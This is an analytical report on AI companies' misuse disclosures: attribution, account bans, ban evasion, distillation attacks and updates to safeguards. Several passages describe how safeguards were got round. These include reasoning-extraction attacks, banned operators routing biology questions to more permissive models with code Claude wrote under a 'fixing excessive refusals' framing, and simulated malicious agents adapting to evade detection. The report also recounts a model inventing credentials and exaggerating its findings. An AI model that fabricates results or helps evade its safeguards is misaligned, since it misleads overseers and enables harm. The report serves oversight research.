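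Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations but not a hospital or small business without such an agreement, and it doesn't let the public check the company's claims.

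Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted evidence that a list of network addresses wouldn't provide. She asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated, and how often people had to step in.

Klein addressed some of this in an interview. He said people had to build the software that ran the operation, which he called the hardest part, and they reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next stage. He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. These details make the claim that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work less dramatic, though saving most of a ten-person team would still be a lot of help.

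The attribution is also hard to check. SC Media objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it reached "high confidence" and that no intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Klein said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and that the targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, since many people share a time zone and a careful spy could fake a schedule. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Klein didn't make them public and said he couldn't disclose everything.

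Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use Claude, a closely watched American model, when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed. They may just have found that Claude worked better.

Some of the exaggeration came from the press. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but SC Media reported that the group had targeted about 30 and compromised only a handful.

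### Does the September 2026 report answer the critics?

It largely answers Beaumont's complaint about indicators, because most of its hacking cases include a list of them. The case study of GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates, appears to have no list. The indicators concern newer operations, so they don't make the GTG-1002 report any easier to verify.

Even a good indicator can support only some of a report's claims. If a ministry finds one of GTG-20006's addresses in its logs, that supports Anthropic's claim that the group attacked the ministry, but it doesn't show that the group was Russian or that Claude helped.

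Easterly would find more detail in this report than in the last one. It describes several of the attackers' automated workflows step by step, identifies which ran without supervision, and lists the reusable instructions that hackers wrote for their agents. But it has little information on how often the agents failed. For instance, Anthropic reports that one of GTG-10007's workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" previously unknown flaws in a month, but doesn't say how many were real.

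### Can a report double as an advertisement?

Kostas T's word "flex" reflects a wider suspicion that a report about how well Claude can hack also promotes Claude. The suspicion is reasonable, but these reports are awkward advertisements because they tell customers that Claude helped criminals steal from companies like theirs. The GTG-1002 report also described the model inventing login details and exaggerating its findings.

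Anthropic's September report also advertises the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, though less obviously, by stating that none of the misuse involved them apart from one distillation case. Anthropic mentions the models' safeguards in the same passage. The safeguards may partly explain this, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three months of the reporting period, which began in December 2025. That left little time for abusers to use it and for investigators to catch them.

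### Data Center Bandwagon

OpenAI's report of 10 June 2026 is a better test of whether self-interest distorts the findings, because it is about a covert campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI needs to run its models.

According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the banned accounts probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, hid their location and posed as Americans. TechSpot reports that the activity ran from late 2025 to early 2026.

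According to OpenAI, China-based actors had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Al Jazeera's *OpenAI says China-based actors stoking opposition to AI data centres* describes one strip in which a businessman with a cigar holds bags of money while a family stares at its bill. Other requests drew on a real regional newspaper's reporting about a grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what power suppliers earn for being available. Fake accounts posted the material on X beside links to genuine news stories. One of their hashtags, #datacentersuccess, seemed to praise the data centres they were criticising.

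The people using the same accounts also targeted Chinese people abroad. They asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise American policy.

"Tech and Tariffs", the other campaign in the June report, attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its X accounts seemed to belong to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, so OpenAI was also reporting on an attack on its own reputation.

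OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. CyberScoop reported that the company rated one campaign at one on the Breakout Scale and the other at two. The rating of one appears in OpenAI's discussion of "Tech and Tariffs", so the data-centre campaign was presumably rated two.

OpenAI argued that the campaigns mattered anyway because they showed Chinese operators testing messages opposing American AI infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient for OpenAI", which was pushing hard for more data centres.

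The subject was already political. In May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had claimed that some of the local opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television investor with a huge data-centre project in Utah, had accused two local organisations of working for China. Both denied it, and Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found that one had annual revenue of only about $200,000. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Representative Brett Guthrie had asked for a briefing on Chinese influence, and Senator Tom Cotton wanted a Justice Department investigation. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's findings to fuel such claims.

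Ben Nimmo of OpenAI tried to prevent that by telling reporters that the debate predated the operation and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded.

Outside researchers mostly agreed with him. Asked about a coordinated Chinese effort, Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR, "We haven't found much". He told Al Jazeera that China's AI work was "interesting but not effective", though improving every month. He also doubted that a serious Chinese campaign would rely on OpenAI. Dina Sadek of Graphika, which had tracked the opposition for a year, said in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that she had seen no organised or large foreign campaign, with two exceptions. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence, reflects US anxiety* called the accusation baseless, but the Chinese state owns the newspaper, which has its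 own interest in the matter.

OpenAI's low rating of the campaign makes its report more credible, because a higher rating would have served the company better. Its self-interest shows more in the choice of subject and the language about American technological leadership. OpenAI probably would not have written a report about a campaign with so few readers if the subject had been unrelated to its business.

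### When X found the same campaign

In late August X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. According to TechSpot, at least two of the images X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's report.

This partly confirms OpenAI's findings, since X can see login records that OpenAI can't. But X released few details, and it may have started from OpenAI's report, in which case the two discoveries aren't independent. Linvill searched for the posts himself and found 59 of the accounts, which had made a total of 90 posts over a few days in January and received no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

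A true report about a tiny campaign can still mislead people if they use it as an excuse to dismiss their real opponents as foreign agents. Only 0.1% of the 200,000 accounts had posted about data centres, but some politicians spoke as if all of them had. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

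### Do the findings centre on America's rivals?

The table shows the number of influence operations in OpenAI's June, August and October 2026 reports and in Anthropic's September report, by where the operators or their organisation seem to come from.

| Company | Russia | China | Iran | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

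Anthropic's other six influence cases came from France, Turkey, Bangladesh, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and an exiled Iranian opposition group, so the objection fits OpenAI's recent reports much better than it fits these cases. OpenAI's older reports were more varied and included operations from Israel and, apparently, the Philippines.

In other areas, Anthropic's findings involve the same countries even more often. All five laboratories in its distillation figures are Chinese. Its surveillance cases come mainly from China, Iran and West Africa, though one involves a company that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean. The hacking cases are harder to count by country because Anthropic gives a language but no country for several of the criminals.

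OpenAI's concentration on authoritarian governments is partly deliberate. The June report describes stopping them as part of the company's mission. The access rules also contribute, because OpenAI doesn't allow people in China to use its models, and any account there breaks that rule regardless of what its owner types. These governments also run a lot of covert campaigns, so even a neutral search would find many of them.

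None of the 14 operations came from the United States. But the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied covert networks, has investigated US operations run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. Perhaps those contractors don't use ChatGPT or Claude for this work, or the companies haven't found them or have chosen not to report them.

### Who can check the reports?

Other companies can confirm the parts of a report that cover activity they saw themselves. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks two months before Anthropic did, which is good evidence that they happened. But Microsoft's records can't show what the hackers asked Claude to do. AI companies that share tips, as OpenAI did over Kenya, can also repeat each other's mistakes.

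Civil-society researchers sometimes have evidence that no company has. All Eyes on Wagner had invoices from the Central African Republic, and could name people and describe the organisation around them. In 2023, the journalists' network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from the company S2T, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic found that the brochure closely matched what a Claude user was building in 2026. The match supports Anthropic's attribution, although a competitor could copy the features. Neither group could read the chat logs, and both depended on leaks, which aren't available in every case.

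Social networks used to give researchers more data. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, by Renée DiResta, describes her former workplace, the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024, many using data from the platforms. In 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers the posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks. Of 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had no likes, so the researchers could show for themselves that hardly anyone had paid attention. DiResta says political pressure then closed the observatory and ended much of this cooperation. AI companies could share similar data, but prompts are more private than tweets, and readers might learn from them how to repeat the abuse.

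The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report on their content moderation in a standard format. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025. It therefore leaves out Claude Code, which GTG-1002 used. Anthropic noted that the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The figures can show how often a company acted, but not whether it identified the right culprit.

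The Act also requires yearly independent audits, but only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether a company complies with the Act, which doesn't require its attributions to be correct. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but as passed it doesn't require independent audits.

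An auditor with confidential access to the logs could check whether the prompts support an attribution. The auditor could also count the investigations that never became public and report, for example, that most concerned allied countries, without revealing anyone's conversations.

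## Does banning accounts stop the abuse?

A ban stops one account from using one company's model. It is harder to tell whether the abuse continues, because the company can no longer watch the person it banned. Some operators in the published cases came back within days, and others had been using a competitor's model all along.

The table shows what a ban might achieve, how each result would look from outside, and what else could explain the same observation.

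| Possible result | What investigators would see | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operation ends | Its websites, fake accounts or attacks go quiet and stay quiet | The operators started again under names nobody has recognised |
| The operation loses time | A gap, then the same activity | The operators were between contracts |
| The operation costs more | Operators pay resellers, split up their work or use worse tools | They would have changed their methods anyway |
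| The operation moves | Another company finds the same people on its service | They were already using both companies' models |
| Investigators learn something | They connect new accounts to old ones, or find victims | They would have learned as much by waiting |

In many published cases, banned users came back or the operation used other companies' models. Cases where the operation ended for good are harder to find, partly because companies rarely report that nothing further happened.

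### Operators who came back

OpenAI exposed the Russian operation "Stop News" in October 2024 and found it again in 2025. The operation was writing for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before. By January 2025, one of its TikTok channels had an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia, so any interruption was probably short.

The operation had changed its methods, though. In 2024 it had produced an unusual number of images with OpenAI's models, but now it rarely did. VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also saw a steep fall in the operation's AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. Instead of generating images, the operators had ChatGPT write video scripts. In the most elaborate cases, they split a script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a prompt for each, apparently to use with another company's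 video model.

The operation drew little attention. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. One video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos. The operation had already been weaker in 2024 than OpenAI first thought, because its apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The ban therefore explains little of why the audience was small in 2025.

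OpenAI banned the Iranian operation STORM-2035 in August 2024, but its June 2025 report lists the operation again under the heading "recidivist". The same report covers "High Five", in which a marketing company in the Philippines produced thousands of comments about the country's politics, many praising President Marcos. OpenAI believes the operators tried several times to return after the first bans, and a firm that sells this work to clients has good reason to do so.

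The quickest return after a ban in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In May, the company's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, and investigators traced the request to the platform. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told governments and other AI companies.

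The platform's operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists still reached Claude through business partners whose contracts prevented Anthropic from storing the conversations. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

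Anthropic learned from the new activity after the return that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal, which the first investigation hadn't established. But a ban delays abuse very little if the user returns within days.

Large organisations can prepare for bans. Alibaba's distillation campaign used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. At that scale, losing an account is routine, and Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts so that it can act against all of them together.

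### The malware developer who threw accounts away

A Russian-speaking malware developer, whose project OpenAI called "ScopeCreep", used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. Banning an account after its owner has abandoned it does nothing by itself to stop the abuse.

OpenAI still found the project through software that looks for hacking across many accounts. The developer had pasted error messages and code into ChatGPT, so investigators could see how the malware worked and which servers controlled it. The malware was spreading through a public code repository disguised as a popular tool for video gamers. OpenAI contacted the company that hosted the repository, which took it down. Some copies had probably reached real computers, but OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution.

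Taking down the repository probably did more good than banning the accounts. The developer could open another ChatGPT account in minutes, but would have had to find new victims without the repository.

### Operators with more than one supplier

According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the hostile users OpenAI found typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the work. For instance, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its phishing with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group had done so.

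An influence operation that OpenAI called "A2Z" may be a case of displacement. OpenAI disrupted it in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same actor. OpenAI called this a striking example of how actors "hop between models", but didn't say whether the actor had moved because of the ban. Axios took the overlap to mean that the actor was using both tools. To tell whether the ban prompted the move, the companies would have to compare when the actor first used Claude with when OpenAI closed its accounts, and they haven't published those dates.

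A ChatGPT ban takes a tool away from someone who had both ChatGPT and Claude accounts from the start and may slow their work, but someone who replaced ChatGPT with Claude may have lost only a few days.

### Stolen keys and fraudulent resellers

Some abusers use other people's accounts. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which thieves collect API keys and login details that customers exposed by mistake, and brokers sell them to resellers, who use each one until it stops working.

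The French-speaking political hacker who relied on stolen keys kept switching between them and mixed the hacking traffic with the key owners' own. The hacker targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. Disabling a stolen key would have interrupted its owner's business, and the hacker would have moved on to the next one.

Another criminal, GTG-50020, stole several AI companies' keys from a firm that tests AI products, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, but every attempt failed.

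Some resellers also cheat their buyers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. An honest customer could therefore be banned for what a stranger did with their account.

Anthropic can now require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of being resold or used from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail the check. This does little to stop someone using a stolen API key, because the key's real owner would pass the check.

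### Evidence that bans help

Some bans came early enough to matter. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. The developers had prepared more than 255 fake social media identities but apparently had not used them.

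The French agency's network of fake news sites is weaker evidence. Anthropic acted before the network had an audience, but most influence operations never attract an audience, so this one might have failed without a ban.

Other bans came late. The Iranian operation that invented seven journalists had been placing articles for about 15 months when OpenAI announced its ban in October 2026, CNA reported. OpenAI banned the Russian operation described in the same report after politicians in several countries had commented on its stories.

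In Anthropic's weapons cases, the word "disrupted" can overstate what a ban achieves. The company defines it as banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. The ban ended Claude's help, but the weapons programme may well have continued.

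Sharing information about abuse can limit the harm even after a banned user switches to another model. Anthropic told Apple and Google how the fraudulent dating network had hidden features from their app stores' reviewers. If the stores removed the apps, the operators would lose their route to victims, whichever model wrote the messages. Anthropic doesn't say whether the stores did so. Similarly, hacking victims who learn that their passwords were stolen can change them.

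### What would a proper test look like?

The best evidence would come from comparing operators a company banned with similar ones it did not ban. No such study of AI services seems to be public. The nearest research is on Wikipedia, where *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) examined 8,551 pairs of accounts, each made up of a banned account and one the same person opened later.

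The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and their writing style. When matching a new account to its banned predecessor, software trained on these similarities usually ranked the right one at or near the top. It was worse at predicting which banned users would return. The study compared people who came back with banned users who didn't, so it can't show how much vandalism the bans prevented. It also includes only the returns that somebody noticed, so it probably misses careful evaders.

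Abusers who remain can also learn from bans what to avoid. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) tested this in a simulated social network with 100 honest AI agents and 10 malicious ones. After each of five rounds of bans, the surviving malicious agents studied what the banned ones had done and changed their behaviour. The share of malicious agents that the software detected fell from about 90% to 75%. The software banned no honest agents, but real services have far fewer abusers per honest user, so this result doesn't show that they could avoid banning honest users.

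A real case fits the same pattern. In 2022 Meta noticed that a Chinese influence operation posted during Chinese office hours, when most Americans were asleep. In 2025, after a tip from Meta, OpenAI found the operators using ChatGPT to ask for the best times to reach their audience. OpenAI thinks they may have been adapting.

A company could run a fair test of bans on a minor harm such as spam. It could immediately ban a random half of the spammers it finds, ban the rest a month later, and compare how much spam from each group appears on the public internet. Delaying bans this way would be unjustifiable for people who are breaking into hospital computer systems.

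### Models that no one can ban you from

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where there is no account to close and no company sees the prompts. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that these models were about four months behind closed ones. If so, a ban may only keep someone from a given ability until an open-weight model with that ability comes out.

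The campaign to smear Sanae Takaichi, for example, went ahead without ChatGPT's help, probably with Chinese models that the operators ran themselves, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI describes the wider effort as having at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and an organisation of that size can easily afford the computers to run its own models.

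Most abusers have less money. The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people would have to rent it from a hosting company, which can also close accounts. Someone also needs the skill to install the model and connect it to other tools, though a closed model can help with some of this. In 2025, for example, China-linked hackers asked ChatGPT for help running DeepSeek on their own machines.

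Some people who already had open models used Claude anyway, which suggests that the best closed models are still worth some trouble. Mali's surveillance system runs on a local model, but the consultant who built it used Claude for the engineering. A Chinese military researcher writing software to plan attacks on air defences had a self-hosted model and also used Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. These people might not bother with closed models next year if open models catch up. Last year's models are probably already good enough for writing propaganda posts or scam messages.

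### When is a few months' delay worth having?

The delay caused by a ban matters most when the operation has a deadline. If a ban stops an operation three weeks before an election and the operators need a month to recover, the effect on that vote is much the same as if they had given up. The Kenyan operator was writing about the 2027 election in 2026, so they had plenty of time to find another tool.

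Defenders against hacking can use the time to find and fix flaws with the better model before attackers get an equivalent one. This helps only if defenders have access to that model and their customers install the fixes, so a hospital that hasn't updated its software for two years gains almost nothing from four more months.

Four months is short compared with a biological research programme that lasts years. It may still be worth having, because the worst outcome is so bad and governments could use the time to improve the screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines. A ban is most likely to hold back novices, who can't easily run a large model themselves and need the most help from it.

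With surveillance software, when a ban comes matters more than how long it delays the work. Stopping the Gulf project at the pilot stage may have protected the people it was meant to profile, but the Malian system was already running when the ban came.

Fraudsters don't need the newest model. The dating network's human staff already got suggested replies from another company's small model. But fraud harms people every day, so even a short interruption would spare some victims. How much it helps depends on how fast the operators can switch to another model.

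### Should companies ban people together?

If only one company bans an operator, the operator tends to move its work to wherever the safeguards are weakest. The biology platform did this automatically. A coordinated ban would make it much harder for the operator to move, and the companies could combine what they had seen. OpenAI recognised the actor behind "A2Z" only because Anthropic had published enough detail about its own case.

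If AI companies shared a blacklist, one mistaken judgement could shut an innocent person out of every major AI service. Someone Anthropic bans by mistake can currently use ChatGPT or Gemini while they appeal. Without that alternative, a freelance programmer could lose their livelihood over a false positive. Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in early 2026. People whose keys are stolen are especially at risk. If Anthropic had reported the political hacker's traffic under the names of the keys' owners, the blacklist would have shut out the victims of the theft.

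Companies may also be reluctant to question each other's warnings. If Google ignored a warning from OpenAI about a user who then hurt somebody, Google would look negligent, but few people would hear about a customer it wrongly turned away.

Sharing evidence about a banned user is safer than sharing a list of names. After OpenAI's tip about Kenya, Anthropic investigated for itself before it removed an account. Such an investigation works less well when the person has only just signed up with the second company, because it has no history to check. That company could withhold its riskiest features for a while instead of refusing the customer. A company that reverses a ban should also tell everyone it warned.

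## How does observed misuse change models, classifiers and safety rules?

A ban affects one user, but what investigators learn from the case can make the product harder for others to abuse. Some changes take days, while others have to wait for the next model or a revised usage policy. By then, the people whose misuse led to them may have stopped or switched to other methods.

The table lists six things a company can change, roughly from fastest to slowest. The second column is partly inferred from how Anthropic describes its teams.

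| What changes | Who probably decides | How long it takes | What staff can work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | Investigators and detection engineers | Days | Chat logs and account records |
| System prompt | Safeguards and training staff | Potentially very little time, since nobody retrains the model | A description of the problem |
| Classifier or probe | Detection engineers | Not published | Flagged conversations and artificial examples |
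| Reward model | Training staff, advised by safeguards staff | Probably months | Rated answers and expert advice |
| Usage policy | Policy staff | About a year between revisions | Investigations and outside expertise |
| Safety framework | Senior management | No fixed period | Mostly tests before release |

### Quick fixes

OpenAI's response to a distillation campaign in July 2026 shows how one finding can lead to several of these changes. The operators wanted the models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its final answer. These steps can contain information that the answer leaves out.

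The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users. Investigators then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and shut it down by 28 July. OpenAI therefore stopped the activity within four days of this spike, but almost four weeks after the first requests. It linked a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot, but couldn't tell whether everyone involved belonged to the same operation.

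OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and widened its monitoring for related networks. It also changed the software around the models, a kind of fix that doesn't require retraining. OpenAI encrypts the models' hidden reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with each request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. One fix closed a pathway that could have let someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

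Outside researchers had found related weaknesses in early July by testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told the companies, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked. OpenAI was learning from abusers and researchers at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fix came from each.

Staff can also quickly change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation starts. When detection or testing turns up harmful answers, Anthropic's safeguards staff can work with the people who train Claude to adjust this prompt for a model already in use. They can reverse the change just as easily if Claude starts refusing sensible requests. But the change only gives the model new instructions, and many jailbreaks work by getting a model to ignore its instructions.

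### Updating classifiers and probes

In Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Guru and colleagues found that counting techniques was a poor way to spot the most dangerous users. Anthropic therefore extended its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques associated with high risk scores. It also began developing signals for behaviour that the MITRE catalogue doesn't describe well, such as an agent changing its plan during an attack without asking anyone.

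Anthropic also added real-time checks to its most capable models. These block requests with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. Security professionals can apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program if they want to do riskier work that also helps defenders, such as looking for software flaws.

The study covered bans from March 2025 onwards and came out in June 2026. Anthropic had presumably responded to individual cases in the meantime, but evidence of the overall pattern took more than a year to collect. Guru and colleagues don't report how many more attackers the updated classifiers caught, or how many innocent programmers they blocked.

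The risk scores also depend partly on Anthropic's existing classifiers, which help set the points for impact. If a classifier underrates some kind of attack, the accounts responsible will get lower scores, and staff will have less reason to improve the classifier where it is weakest. When the researchers removed their grade for technical skill from the score, the ranking of the accounts barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings. That check doesn't show how the ranking would change without the classifiers' contribution.

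*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a 2022 paper by Markov, Zhang and colleagues, describes how OpenAI used real traffic to build a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The existing classifier scored a large random sample of text from OpenAI's service, with personal details masked. The researchers then selected a smaller set for people to label, including random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near the middle, where the classifier was least certain. They added the labelled texts to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

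Harmful text is rare, so labellers given only random samples would have spent most of their time on harmless text. The high-scoring texts supplied more examples of rare harms, and those with borderline scores helped the classifier learn to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. But if the classifier gave a harmful text a very low score, the mistake was likely to be caught only through random sampling.

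Language models have since taken over much of the labelling and can also write the examples. Anthropic trains its weapons classifiers on artificial conversations, so staff can prepare for a new kind of dangerous request without waiting for more people to try it. This is faster and exposes fewer people to disturbing material. But artificial examples cover only what the staff and the model came up with, whereas the 2022 method used what users had actually written. Anthropic still needs real conversations to measure how often the finished classifier blocks innocent people.

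### Training the model to answer differently

A reward model scores possible answers during training, and training pushes the main model towards answers that score well. Changing the reward model can affect behaviour in many situations, including ones that nobody wrote a rule for. The change reaches users only after the company trains and releases a new version of the main model.

Expert advice and testing can also prompt such changes, without any observed abuse. Anthropic's safeguards staff took advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support company, on conversations about self-harm and passed it to the training team. A classifier that only blocked these conversations wouldn't have made Claude's answers more careful. Anthropic gives no figures on how much the answers improved. It also introduced controls on computer use without having observed any abuse, because testers found a risk of spam before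 the tool's release.

According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their hidden reasoning, while still giving explanations to people with legitimate reasons for asking. The company presented two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, 16 weeks after it shut down the July campaign.

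The software around the new models has also changed. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the new models' hidden reasoning. That reasoning is usable only with the conversation that produced it, and if someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Classifiers check both requests and output, including anything a model passes to other software tools. OpenAI had identified in September that it needed more checks on those tools, so it acted on at least one known gap within two months.

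### How good is the evidence that the fix worked?

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For attacks aimed at the reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

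The test was demanding in some respects. OpenAI used six different models as attackers and let them adapt to the system's responses. Adaptive attacks are much harder to withstand than a fixed list of old ones. The fall from more than half to one in 500 is also too large to dismiss as noise.

However, OpenAI designed the attacks, ran the test and chose which results to publish. It also changed the model and the safeguards together, so the figures can't separate their effects. Testing the new model with the old safeguards as well would have made the comparison more useful. The six AI attackers may also have more similar approaches than a large group of people with money at stake and months to experiment.

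If attackers sent another 16,000 requests, about 32 would work at a 0.2% success rate, compared with 8,640 at the old rate. The real numbers could be quite different because OpenAI measured attacks in a test, and an attack may take several requests. But 32 pieces of reasoning would be of little use for training a large model, so the improvement would be valuable even though some attacks would still succeed.

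Attackers will also look for the least protected model or service. Some customers reach OpenAI's models through partner companies, and in September OpenAI was still working to give those versions the same protection as its own products. The older model, GPT-6 Astra, is getting only some of the new protections. The average for one new model is therefore a poor guide to what someone can do when they can choose among several models and providers.

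The published results also leave out innocent users. For example, a teacher might ask a model to explain every step of a solution, and OpenAI would need to show that the new models do this as well as the old ones.

A separate OpenAI experiment helps show how useful a model's hidden reasoning is for training another model. Researchers trained two copies of one pretrained model on another model's work in programming and defensive computer security. One copy's training data included the exact reasoning, while the other's had only what an ordinary user sees, including the final answers and summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better. After more training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and did worse than the other copy with smaller amounts.

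OpenAI takes this as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. That is reasonable, but the advantage seems to depend on the circumstances. Both copies learned from the stronger model, so the experiment doesn't measure the total effect of distillation. Hiding the reasoning may slow copiers down, but they can still learn from the ordinary answers that the company has to give its customers.

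Account enforcement therefore continues alongside the technical fixes. OpenAI says it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation this year, and that the pace rose noticeably in the summer. Those totals measure how much enforcement the company does, but readers can't use them to tell whether copying has declined, because better detection would also raise them.

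For most findings, outsiders have even less information. Anthropic wrote that it had used what it learned from every case in its September 2026 report to strengthen its safeguards. Readers can't judge from such a general statement whether a particular change worked.

### What Anthropic changed in its usage policy

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic published a new usage policy, to take effect on 12 November. The previous version had applied since September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that version reflected the growing capabilities and changing use of the company's products.

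A new section on deceptive campaigns has the clearest link to observed misuse. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* explains that Anthropic connected the section to examples in its September threat report, including the French agency's network of about 70 fake news sites. The agency designed its articles partly to raise the sites' standing with search engines. The new policy forbids planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers, for example by running several sites that support the same claims and falsely presenting them as independent.

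Much of the section restates old rules. The previous policy already banned fake news sites and networks of fake accounts, in rules scattered across its parts on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic had banned the French agency before the rewrite, so it didn't need the new wording to act. The revision is probably more useful to honest customers, such as a marketing firm that wants to know what it may sell, and to staff who have to explain a ban.

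Anthropic's weapons ban now explicitly covers software that guides or controls weapons, the components that make them work, and the arming of drones. Anthropic said it made the change because people had repeatedly tried to use Claude to develop such software, according to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*. The rocket builders in Yemen are one example from Anthropic's September report.

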